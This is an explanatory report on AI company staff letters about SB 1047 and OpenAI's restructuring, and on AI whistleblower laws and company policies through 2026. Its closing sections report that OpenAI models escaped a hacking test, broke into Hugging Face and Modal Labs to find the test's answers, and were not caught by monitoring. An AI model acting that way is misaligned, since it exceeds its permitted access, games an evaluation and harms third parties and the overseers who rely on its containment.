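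OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Elon Musk's xAI supported it, according to Astral Codex Ten. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

On 21 August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, set out the company's objections in a letter to Wiener (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon wrote that OpenAI supported the bill's focus on safety but thought the federal government should regulate frontier models. He argued that weapons risks were a matter of national security, that the relevant experts worked for federal agencies, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and lead engineers to leave California. He did not name a safety duty that OpenAI could not meet or mention the whistleblower clause.

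William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both signed the Right to Warn letter, replied the next day with *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), addressed to Newsom and the leaders of both legislative chambers. They wrote that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by the company's lobbying.

Saunders and Kokotajlo's best argument was that SB 1047 would add little burden, because AI developers had already promised the White House, and later a summit in Seoul, to do most of what it required. Kwon had cited the White House commitments as proof of OpenAI's good practice. If OpenAI was already doing these things, the main change would be that the public could check its compliance and the state could punish a failure. Saunders and Kokotajlo also called the fear of an exodus "contrived", since the rules would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever its offices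 were. That addresses the worry that large companies would move their headquarters, but not the worry that a company might stop offering a model in the state.

They were only partly persuasive on federal regulation. They noted that no existing federal measure protected whistleblowers or could stop a dangerous release, and that leaders in Congress had said they did not want to pass significant AI rules. This shows that rejecting the bill meant having no binding rules for the time being, but it does not refute Kwon's point that one federal agency would regulate weapons risks better than fifty states.

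They also accused OpenAI of bad faith, because Altman had called for regulation in front of Congress and now opposed it. But someone can sincerely want regulation and still oppose a particular bill, so the contrast with Anthropic wasn't enough to support the charge.

The two men accepted a compromise in supporting the bill. In June they had wanted employees to be free to go public after other channels failed, but in August they praised SB 1047 for striking "a careful balance" by protecting only disclosures to government officials.

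OpenAI said it strongly disagreed with the letter's description of its position on SB 1047, Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*. OpenAI did not change its position.

### The employee statement of 9 September

Both chambers had passed SB 1047 by the end of August, and Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it. On 9 September a much larger group of current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published a short statement asking him to sign it.

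They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", for example by making it easier to obtain biological weapons or to hack critical infrastructure. They also said it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test for such dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They called the bill "a meaningful step forward".

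Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signatories, and Axios counted about 120. By the end of the month the bill's sponsors cited more than 120, so people may have kept adding their names. Some signed anonymously.

The best-known signatories had little to fear from their employers. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google the year before. Jan Leike had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Chris Olah was an Anthropic co-founder, and Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI. Both companies viewed the bill favourably, so these three roughly agreed with their employers. Kokotajlo and Saunders also signed, but their views were already well known.

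The less famous signatories were more informative. The San Francisco Standard, which Tech.co quotes, found that 37 signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Only four current OpenAI employees had signed the Right to Warn letter three months earlier, all of them anonymously. Signing had probably become less frightening, because OpenAI had publicly withdrawn its exit terms and a larger group offered more safety. The request was also milder, because supporting a bill that both chambers have passed is ordinary politics and doesn't require employees to suggest that their employer has done anything wrong.

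### What 37 names could show

Those 37 people showed that the companies' lobbyists did not speak for everyone who built the models. This was useful for the governor to know, because OpenAI had just told him that it was joining "other AI labs, developers, experts" in opposing the bill. Their view carried the most weight on whether companies could carry out the tests, because employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI were well placed to know. They knew no more than other well-informed citizens about whether the bill would hurt small companies or whether the federal government should act instead of California.

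The statement did not show how many of the signatories' colleagues agreed with it. OpenAI's 15 signatories were less than 2% of its staff, even by the November 2023 headcount, and as with the Right to Warn letter, it is hard to infer the views of those who did not sign. Measuring support properly would have required a confidential survey of all employees, with a published response rate.

Some AI company employees publicly opposed SB 1047. An online petition, *Open Letter*, asked Newsom to veto the bill and listed 228 signatories by mid-September, although at least four people appear twice. Most were company founders, investors, engineers and academics. The signatories included one person at OpenAI (Lukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind most language models), one at Google, two at the chipmaker Nvidia and three at Meta. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist,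 signed as a professor at New York University.

The OpenAI employees on the two lists, fifteen to one in favour of the bill, are not a reliable measure of opinion among the company's staff. The organisers of the petition against the bill were not specifically recruiting employees of frontier companies, and employees who agreed with OpenAI's management had little reason to sign anything, since the company was already arguing against the bill in Sacramento. The petition does show that some people who understood the technology opposed the bill, and that the opposition was not limited to executives.

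### The opposing letters

Business groups made the broadest attack. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies told Newsom on 6 September that the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". This overstated the bill's duties, most of which called for reasonable care. In judging that care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol and how faithfully the developer had followed it. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and warned that they would duplicate federal work and deter small businesses from using open-source models.

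The open-source objection was more serious than it seems from the $100 million threshold. A startup would rarely train a model that expensive, but it might build its product on one that Meta had released for download. Under SB 1047, Meta would have had to take reasonable care that copies that other people fine-tuned for less than $10 million did not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Once the weights are public, anyone can try to train the safeguards away. A company facing that duty might stop publishing its largest models, and the startup would lose its supplier even though the law did not cover the startup. Supporters could reply that if a downloaded model could help someone cause mass casualties, its developer should hesitate to publish it. The employees' short statement did not discuss the problem.

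Several of the politicians who opposed the bill were fellow Democrats of Newsom, including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, and Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley and wrote against the bill with seven other California members of Congress. A letter to the speaker of the state Assembly, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, challenged the employees' second claim most directly. It said the standards, benchmarks and evaluations needed to carry out the bill were "significantly underdeveloped", so the state lacked the evidence for such a restrictive law.

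The employees said that testing was feasible, while the politicians doubted that it was reliable enough to support legal duties. Both sides could be partly right. A company can ask a model for help with a weapon and have experts judge the answers, and some companies already did so. A reassuring result is harder to interpret, because a more skilled questioner might get more out of the same model. However, a state that waits for mature standards gives companies little reason to develop them quickly.

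### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that it ignored whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wrote that any law should be based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

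Newsom disagreed with the bill's opponents on other points. "We cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", he wrote. He also rejected the main argument in Kwon's letter, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous thirty days, and that he announced on the day of the veto that experts would help the state work on new safeguards.

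His reasons are hard to reconcile. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, that is an argument for a broader law, while the complaint about basic functions is an argument for a narrower one. Wiener made the same criticism, summarising the message as being that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He regretted that the governor's office had not raised these points while legislators could still amend the bill.

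The remark about high-risk settings reflects a disagreement about where danger comes from. A regulator who looks at how companies use AI will see little to worry about in a chatbot that mainly drafts emails. The bill's supporters worried that the same chatbot could help a terrorist, a risk that depends on the model's abilities, whatever its main purpose.

None of Newsom's objections applied to the whistleblower clause, which covered models of any size and required no testing. He mentioned neither the clause nor the employees. Exactly a year after the veto, California enacted SB 53, a narrower law that protects some whistleblowers.

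The statement seems to have had little effect on Newsom's decision. He already accepted that the danger was serious, and he objected to the bill's design, which the signatories had barely addressed. They were also a small part of a large campaign. In their press release *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, list unions, Hollywood artists and more than 70 academics among its supporters, and say over 4,000 people phoned the governor's office in September. Former employees had more influence earlier in the year, when legislators were still writing the whistleblower clause.

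### April 2025: the brief in Musk's lawsuit

The next dispute was over OpenAI's structure. Investors had reportedly disliked the nonprofit's control of the business since the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. In 2024, OpenAI began planning to turn the business into an independent company that the nonprofit would no longer govern. OpenAI had to finish the change by the end of 2025 to receive all of a $40 billion investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank.

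Musk was already suing OpenAI over its turn towards profit. On 11 April 2025 twelve former employees asked the judge for permission to file an amicus brief, in which people who are not parties to a case offer the court information or arguments. Lawrence Lessig, who had advised the Right to Warn group, filed the request. The twelve included four of the five former OpenAI employees who had signed the Right to Warn letter by name: Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton and Carroll Wainwright. Rosie Campbell, who had signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, also took part.

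Twelve former OpenAI employees argued that the company would "fundamentally violate its mission" if its nonprofit gave up control, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit*. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that they accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them to it. They said the company had used its nonprofit structure to recruit people and had repeatedly assured staff that the nonprofit's control was critical to carrying out the mission.

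The former employees had first-hand knowledge of this subject, which they often lacked when they warned about future models. That twelve people remember similar assurances is good evidence of what OpenAI told its staff, but weaker evidence of a legal duty, because a company can describe its structure to a recruit without promising never to change it. Because Musk owned xAI, OpenAI could also present the former employees who supported his claims as helping a rival.

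The judge rejected the request while ruling on OpenAI's motion to dismiss claims. At that stage, a court generally assumes that the plaintiff's alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The brief consisted partly of further facts, so it could not help with that question. The refusal therefore does not show whether the judge believed the former employees.

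### The letter to two attorneys general

A second group sent a 25-page letter on 17 April to Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and published it six days later as *Not for Private Gain* (2025). More than 30 people signed, including Hinton, Lessig, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* and reports in other outlets.

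Ten signatories had worked at OpenAI. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine, but her list leaves out Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser who spoke for the group to the Associated Press. Five of the ten had also joined the court brief, so seventeen former employees joined the letter, the brief, or both. No current employee signed either document by name.

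The signatories based their case on OpenAI's founding documents. "OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but building AGI is not its mission", they wrote. The mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the law required the nonprofit to serve that mission. They reminded the officials that OpenAI's leaders had stressed the importance of the nonprofit's safeguards as recently as 2023. They asked Bonta and Jennings to halt the restructuring, demand more information from the company, and make sure the nonprofit kept control.

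Another coalition of California charities, foundations and unions had written to Bonta earlier that month, mainly to insist that the nonprofit receive a fair price for what it gave up. The former employees went further, because they believed no price would be enough. A nonprofit that sold its control for many billions of dollars could fund a lot of medical research, but it could not stop the company from releasing a dangerous model. "Ultimately, I'm worried about who owns and controls this technology once it's created", Hedley said.

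OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "will be strengthened" and that the business would become a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. A spokesperson noted that Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", was also a public benefit corporation, and that Anthropic and xAI did not support a nonprofit. The group answered that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed the letter worked at Anthropic. Todor Markov, who had joined the court brief, did work there. OpenAI's reply did not answer the main objection, because a nonprofit can grow richer while losing its power over the company.

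### What OpenAI adopted instead

In May, OpenAI abandoned the plan for an independent company. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would control it (Nolan, 2025, *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). OpenAI said it made this decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of the two attorneys general.

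OpenAI changed course less than two weeks after the letter was published, which suggests that the letter helped. But Musk's lawsuit and the coalition of charities were also putting pressure on the company, and nobody outside the talks knows what the officials told it. Bonta and Jennings probably had the most influence, because they were responsible for protecting charitable assets and could block the restructuring. A long fight with either of them would also have put part of SoftBank's money at risk. The signatories, who had no such power, gave the two officials a detailed legal argument for challenging OpenAI.

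OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the new corporation and received about a quarter of its shares. Investors also gained, because ordinary shares replaced an arrangement that had capped their profits. The former employees thus got their clearest request, that the nonprofit stay in charge. How much the foundation's control matters will depend on whether its directors can ever use it against the wishes of investors and staff, as the board tried and failed to do in 2023.

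## 2025 and 2026: what whistleblower laws and company policies now protect

In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which protects some employees of AI companies who report a catastrophic risk, even if their employer has broken no law. This addressed one of the main complaints in the Right to Warn letter, that ordinary whistleblower laws covered only illegal conduct. But SB 53 protects reports to managers and officials, not to the public, and by August 2026 Congress had not passed a broader federal bill. Company policies provide few of the protections missing from the law.

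### Why a legal danger fell outside the older laws

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects only employees who report a violation of law, so before SB 53 it did not cover a warning about a dangerous model that broke no law. The protection it does give is fairly strong. Employers may not adopt policies that forbid such reports, and the attorney general runs a hotline to receive them.

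No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has instead protected particular groups, such as railway workers and employees of food companies, as LawAI explains. An AI employee can use the securities laws if, for example, her company misleads investors about its technology, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even if no law or rule was broken, but it applies only to government employees. A government scientist whose tests show that a model is dangerous can therefore report the result with legal protection that a tester at OpenAI lacks.

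Courts in many states also forbid dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy. An employee can't rely on this rule, because even a lawyer will struggle to predict how a particular court would apply it to a warning about AI.

### Whom and what SB 53 covers

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify from public information only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. More companies have probably qualified since then.

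Every employee of these companies can report a violation of SB 53 itself, because section 1102.5 covers violations of any law. This is useful because SB 53 turned several voluntary promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. In 2024 Jacob Hilton complained that the public couldn't tell whether OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework. An employee who sees her company break a framework published under SB 53 can now report it to the attorney general as a violation of law.

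Reports of a danger that breaks no law get narrower protection. Only a "covered employee" may make them, which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include:

- theft of a model's weights that leads to injury or loss of property;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
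- a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A broad reading of "covered employees" includes everyone who works on information security, because they all help prevent the theft of model weights, while a narrow reading includes only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. LawAI expects that most employees whose work relates to safety are covered, but thinks a court may have to decide.

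Narrow definitions have weakened whistleblower laws before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at listed companies. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases filed under it were dismissed, many because the whistleblower worked for a subsidiary of the listed company (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, 2026). Congress later amended the law to cover subsidiaries.

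SB 53 also leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to probe models for weaknesses. An earlier version of the bill covered them, and a California State Assembly analysis lists their removal among the amendments. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late changes narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

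The danger must also qualify as a catastrophic risk, defined as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

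These conditions exclude some obvious dangers. If a model would help a criminal gang shut down hospital computers, the risk doesn't count no matter how many patients might die, because people would be directing the attack. A risk of hundreds of deaths doesn't count either if they would happen separately over several months. An employee who expects 40 deaths has no protection for saying so unless she can point to a violation of law. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, covers a significant danger to even one person.

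### Reporting a danger and proving retaliation

A covered employee may take her concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. She needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, so she can be protected even if she is wrong. She doesn't have to try internal channels first. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) does not include journalists, outside evaluators or the public among these recipients.

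SB 53 bars frontier developers from making or enforcing any policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, by posting a notice at work or writing to them every year. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one would now be illegal to the extent that it stopped a covered employee from going to the attorney general. A promise not to criticise the company to a newspaper would not break this part of the law.

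Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. They must update the person who made a report monthly on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except any whom a report accuses. SB 1047's whistleblower clause had contained similar duties.

An employee can use the channel if she reports in good faith, but she is protected from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. LawAI points out that someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under this section if the company fired her.

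If she does have a claim, she has to show only that her report was probably a contributing factor in the punishment, even if it was not the only one. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons if she had kept quiet. This helps her because an employer can nearly always offer another reason. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch a few weeks earlier. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies.

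A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. The court must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. The dismissed SpaceX employees waited more than three years without a ruling, so an early order could help an employee more than damages later.

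Fines are a much weaker deterrent to retaliation than the employee's own lawsuit, after which the company may have to pay damages and her lawyers' fees. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A $10,000 fine is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million.

SB 53 protects people who report a danger, but it doesn't ensure that anyone acts on their reports. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if no law has been broken, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

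### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced on 15 May 2025, would protect more people and cover smaller dangers. It includes contractors and former employees in any role, and sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Whistleblowers could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or a manager with the power to act.

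The bill covers violations of federal law and any "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It also covers security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. William Saunders's account of engineers who could have copied GPT-4 would fit this last category, and he would not have had to show what a thief might do with the model.

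An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the department had not ruled within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation including her legal costs. Her employer could not make her waive these rights or force her into private arbitration.

The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" could weaken the bill's protection for employees. Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, found no precedent for the phrase in federal whistleblower law. They argue that an employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. The company could point to almost any response, such as a short review or a new committee, and claim that the employee had no protection. They recommend deleting the phrase and protecting reports of the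 danger itself.

The objection is strong. The bill protects conduct that the employee "reasonably believes" falls within its terms, so she might win even if a court later judged the company's response adequate. But she would still have to argue about the company's whole handling of a technical problem, and the company would hold most of the records.

The bill is also weaker than SB 53 on contracts. It would make a non-disclosure agreement unenforceable against someone who had made a protected report, but would not prohibit companies from writing one. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that broad agreements deter people even when a court would refuse to enforce them, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. Sayidali and colleagues propose copying the SEC's rule, under which imposing such an agreement is itself a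 violation.

Another gap is equity, which the bill doesn't mention. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested equity as unsettled. An engineer with a salary of $300,000 who spent a year out of work after making a report would get $600,000 in double back pay. If she also lost the chance to sell $2 million of equity in a tender offer, she would need a court to treat that as a loss the company had to compensate. Gitau and colleagues also want the bill to cover visa status, since an employer can threaten a foreign researcher's right to stay in the country, and to protect staff of outside organisations that test models.

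The Senate referred the bill to its health and labour committee, where it had not reached a vote more than a year later. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also included whistleblower protections. Neither the bill nor the amendment had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August.

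Delay would matter more if Congress cancelled state AI laws in the meantime. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the White House has urged Congress to do so. Depending on how Congress worded such a law, employees could lose SB 53's protection before they had a federal replacement.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's SB 53 in many respects but, as the law firm Davis Polk notes, has no whistleblower section. The original proposal protected employees, contractors and corporate officers. Cooley, another law firm, writes that the amendments Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 removed these protections, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates the removal to an earlier change in the bill.

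New York's general whistleblower law still protects AI employees in the state who report dangers to public health and safety, and it has no billion-dollar threshold. An amendment published by the New York State Senate in 2021 extended the law to reports "whether or not within the scope of the employee's job duties". An engineer in New York who works on advertising software may therefore have better protection for reporting a dangerous model than a colleague with the same job in San Francisco.

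Illinois enacted its own law on frontier AI in 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law's whistleblower duties also begin on 1 January 2027, a year before large companies must publish safety frameworks and submit to audits. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises protections and internal reporting processes for covered employees, and a ban on retaliation for reporting violations of the new law in good faith. The state's general whistleblower statute already protects any employee who in good faith reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

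Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, this protection applies from August 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors and former staff. LawAI notes that it also covers family members, which could help someone whose spouse works at the same company.

The directive also protects some people who go public. An employee qualifies if she has reported a breach to an authority and the authority has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Of these laws, the directive comes closest to the fourth Right to Warn principle, and its deadline settles who decides that other processes have failed.

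But the directive covers only breaches of law, so it does not cover dangers that the AI Act permits. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", so ignoring a serious danger could itself be a breach. This may not help with a model used only inside the company, because the Act exempts much of the research and development done before a model reaches the market. The directive is also unlikely to help an employee in California in a dispute with her American employer.

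### Did the staff letters influence these laws?

The best evidence concerns OpenAI's exit agreements, not the letters. When Coons and Grassley announced their bill, they said that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discouraged AI employees from reporting to the government (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). LawAI credits the exposure of OpenAI's contracts with first drawing legislators' attention to AI whistleblowers. Grassley had also pursued the company over the same contracts in 2024.

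There is no comparable evidence that the Right to Warn letter shaped SB 53 or the federal bill. Both address the letter's complaint about legal dangers, but their drafters could have taken that idea from protections federal employees have had for decades. SB 53's anonymous channel resembles the letter's second principle but comes more directly from the clause in SB 1047, which insiders' accounts had probably helped shape. The letter may have helped by keeping the subject in the news. Evidence that the September 2024 staff statement shaped SB 53 is also lacking.

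### What the companies have promised

In 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns. It offers staff several internal routes for reporting, including the company's anonymous hotline. It also forbids retaliation for good-faith reports and recognises employees' right to go to government agencies. The law already required much of this. The policy does not allow employees to publish confidential information about a danger, even if every internal route has failed.

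In October 2024 Anthropic added two relevant promises to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the executive responsible for it. Any non-disparagement clause the company used would leave people free to raise safety concerns publicly and to disclose that the clause existed. The second promise goes further than SB 53 because it covers public criticism, but it doesn't permit employees to reveal confidential evidence.

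In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies and found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Google DeepMind and Meta were among the other six. Employees and journalists can hold managers to a published policy, though publishing it doesn't prove that the company follows it.

Companies have also promised to work with independent evaluators, but this may not give employees the "independent organization" that the Right to Warn signatories wanted. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that included a commitment to partner with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Koch, who founded the whistleblower group AIWI, argues that under such voluntary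 arrangements a company shares only what it wants to.

The accord gives evaluators access to a company, but it doesn't give an employee the right to speak to them on her own initiative. This mattered within days, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute involving their contacts with outside safety groups. OpenAI said they had broken rules on sensitive information, which they deny. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Their request suggests that the company's policy didn't already contain a clear promise.

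### Law and policy against the four principles

The table compares the principles in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* with the laws in force in December 2026 and with what OpenAI and Anthropic have promised.

| Principle | Law | Company policy |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on risk-related criticism, and no loss of vested benefits for it | **Partly met.** SB 53 bans contracts that block protected reports, but not contracts that block public criticism. It does not mention equity. | **Partly met.** OpenAI dropped its one-sided clauses but kept mutual ones. Anthropic promised to exempt safety concerns. |
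| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation | **Partly met.** SB 53 requires an anonymous channel whose reports reach directors. It requires no outside check on anonymity and no independent recipient. | **Partly met.** Both companies offer anonymous internal reporting, but staff have to trust the company to protect their identity. |
| Freedom to raise concerns with the public, the board, regulators or independent experts, while protecting trade secrets | **Partly met.** Covered employees can go to managers and officials, but not to the public or outside experts. | **Partly met.** Both companies accept internal criticism. OpenAI's 2026 dismissals leave it unclear how freely staff may talk to outside experts. |
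| No retaliation for publishing confidential information after other processes fail | **Unmet** in the United States. **Partly met** in the EU, for breaches of law only. | **Unmet.** Neither company has adopted this principle in the policies described above. |

The federal bill would not change the fourth row because it protects only reports to officials and managers. Gitau and colleagues propose also protecting public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

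### A dangerous but legal deployment

Suppose an AI company in San Francisco lets its newest model run experiments on the company's servers overnight. An engineer finds that the monitoring system misses many of the model's actions. She believes the model could escape the servers and attack other companies' computers. Her managers tell her the work can't wait.

Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI. In July 2026, its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. This account comes from the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times.

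The engineer's job affects her protection under SB 53. She is almost certainly a covered employee if she works on monitoring AI agents, but she may not be if she maintains the servers and noticed the problem by chance. Contractors have no protection under SB 53.

She then has to consider how much damage she expects. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed kinds of incident, but it must threaten more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of property. The law sets no minimum probability. If she thinks the most likely result is $200 million of damage, with a 1% chance of more than $1 billion, her lawyer could argue that the 1% chance is a "foreseeable and material risk". A court might disagree, and she would find out only after reporting her concern.

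If she qualifies, her complaint to her managers already counts as a protected report. She can also use the anonymous channel, though her managers will probably guess it was her. The directors should see that report within three months, which is a long time if the model runs every night. She can also go straight to the attorney general, who may have no power to stop a legal deployment.

Her best option may be to check whether the deployment is actually legal. Large developers have to send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, usually every three months. If the company's published framework promises working monitors, or its latest summary misleadingly describes the monitoring as reliable, the company may have violated SB 53. She could then report a breach of law under section 1102.5, which protects every employee and has no damage threshold. The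 attorney general could also investigate the violation.

Under the federal bill, she would not need to predict $1 billion of damage, and she could take her concern to a member of Congress. The managers' flat refusal would help her show that the company had failed to respond appropriately. If they had instead promised a review in six months, her case would be harder to make.

If the attorney general does nothing and she gives the monitoring records to a newspaper, neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect her. The company could dismiss her and might sue her for revealing confidential information. She could instead sign a public letter with her colleagues that leaves out the records, but SB 53 would not protect that either. They would have to rely on federal labour law, which may not cover a letter that is only about public safety.

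## July 2026: the Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing the most advanced AI research, in case the world ever needs them. Signatories of earlier letters had often feared their employers, but Anthropic's chief executive signed this statement, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Five months earlier, staff at rival companies had signed a joint protest letter in large numbers.

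### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to join Anthropic in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or killing people without human oversight. Both companies later accepted the military's terms.

The signatories thought officials were dividing the companies "with fear that the other will give in", according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." An OpenAI manager who expects Google to accept a contract has a reason to accept it first. If hundreds of Google employees publicly object, she may think Google is less likely to accept and feel safer refusing.

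The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company or political group. They verified signatures but let people withhold their names. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted more than 450 signatories, all current employees. Almost 400 of them worked at Google, and about half had given their names. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 900 people had signed by 10 March, while TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* put the total at almost a thousand.

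Employees at each company now knew what many employees at the other company thought, but still didn't know what its executives would decide. Some later signed, in a personal capacity, an amicus brief supporting Anthropic's legal case.

### The breach at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. They were looking for the answers to the test, which measured their hacking skills, as Nolan explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a more capable research model. They also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

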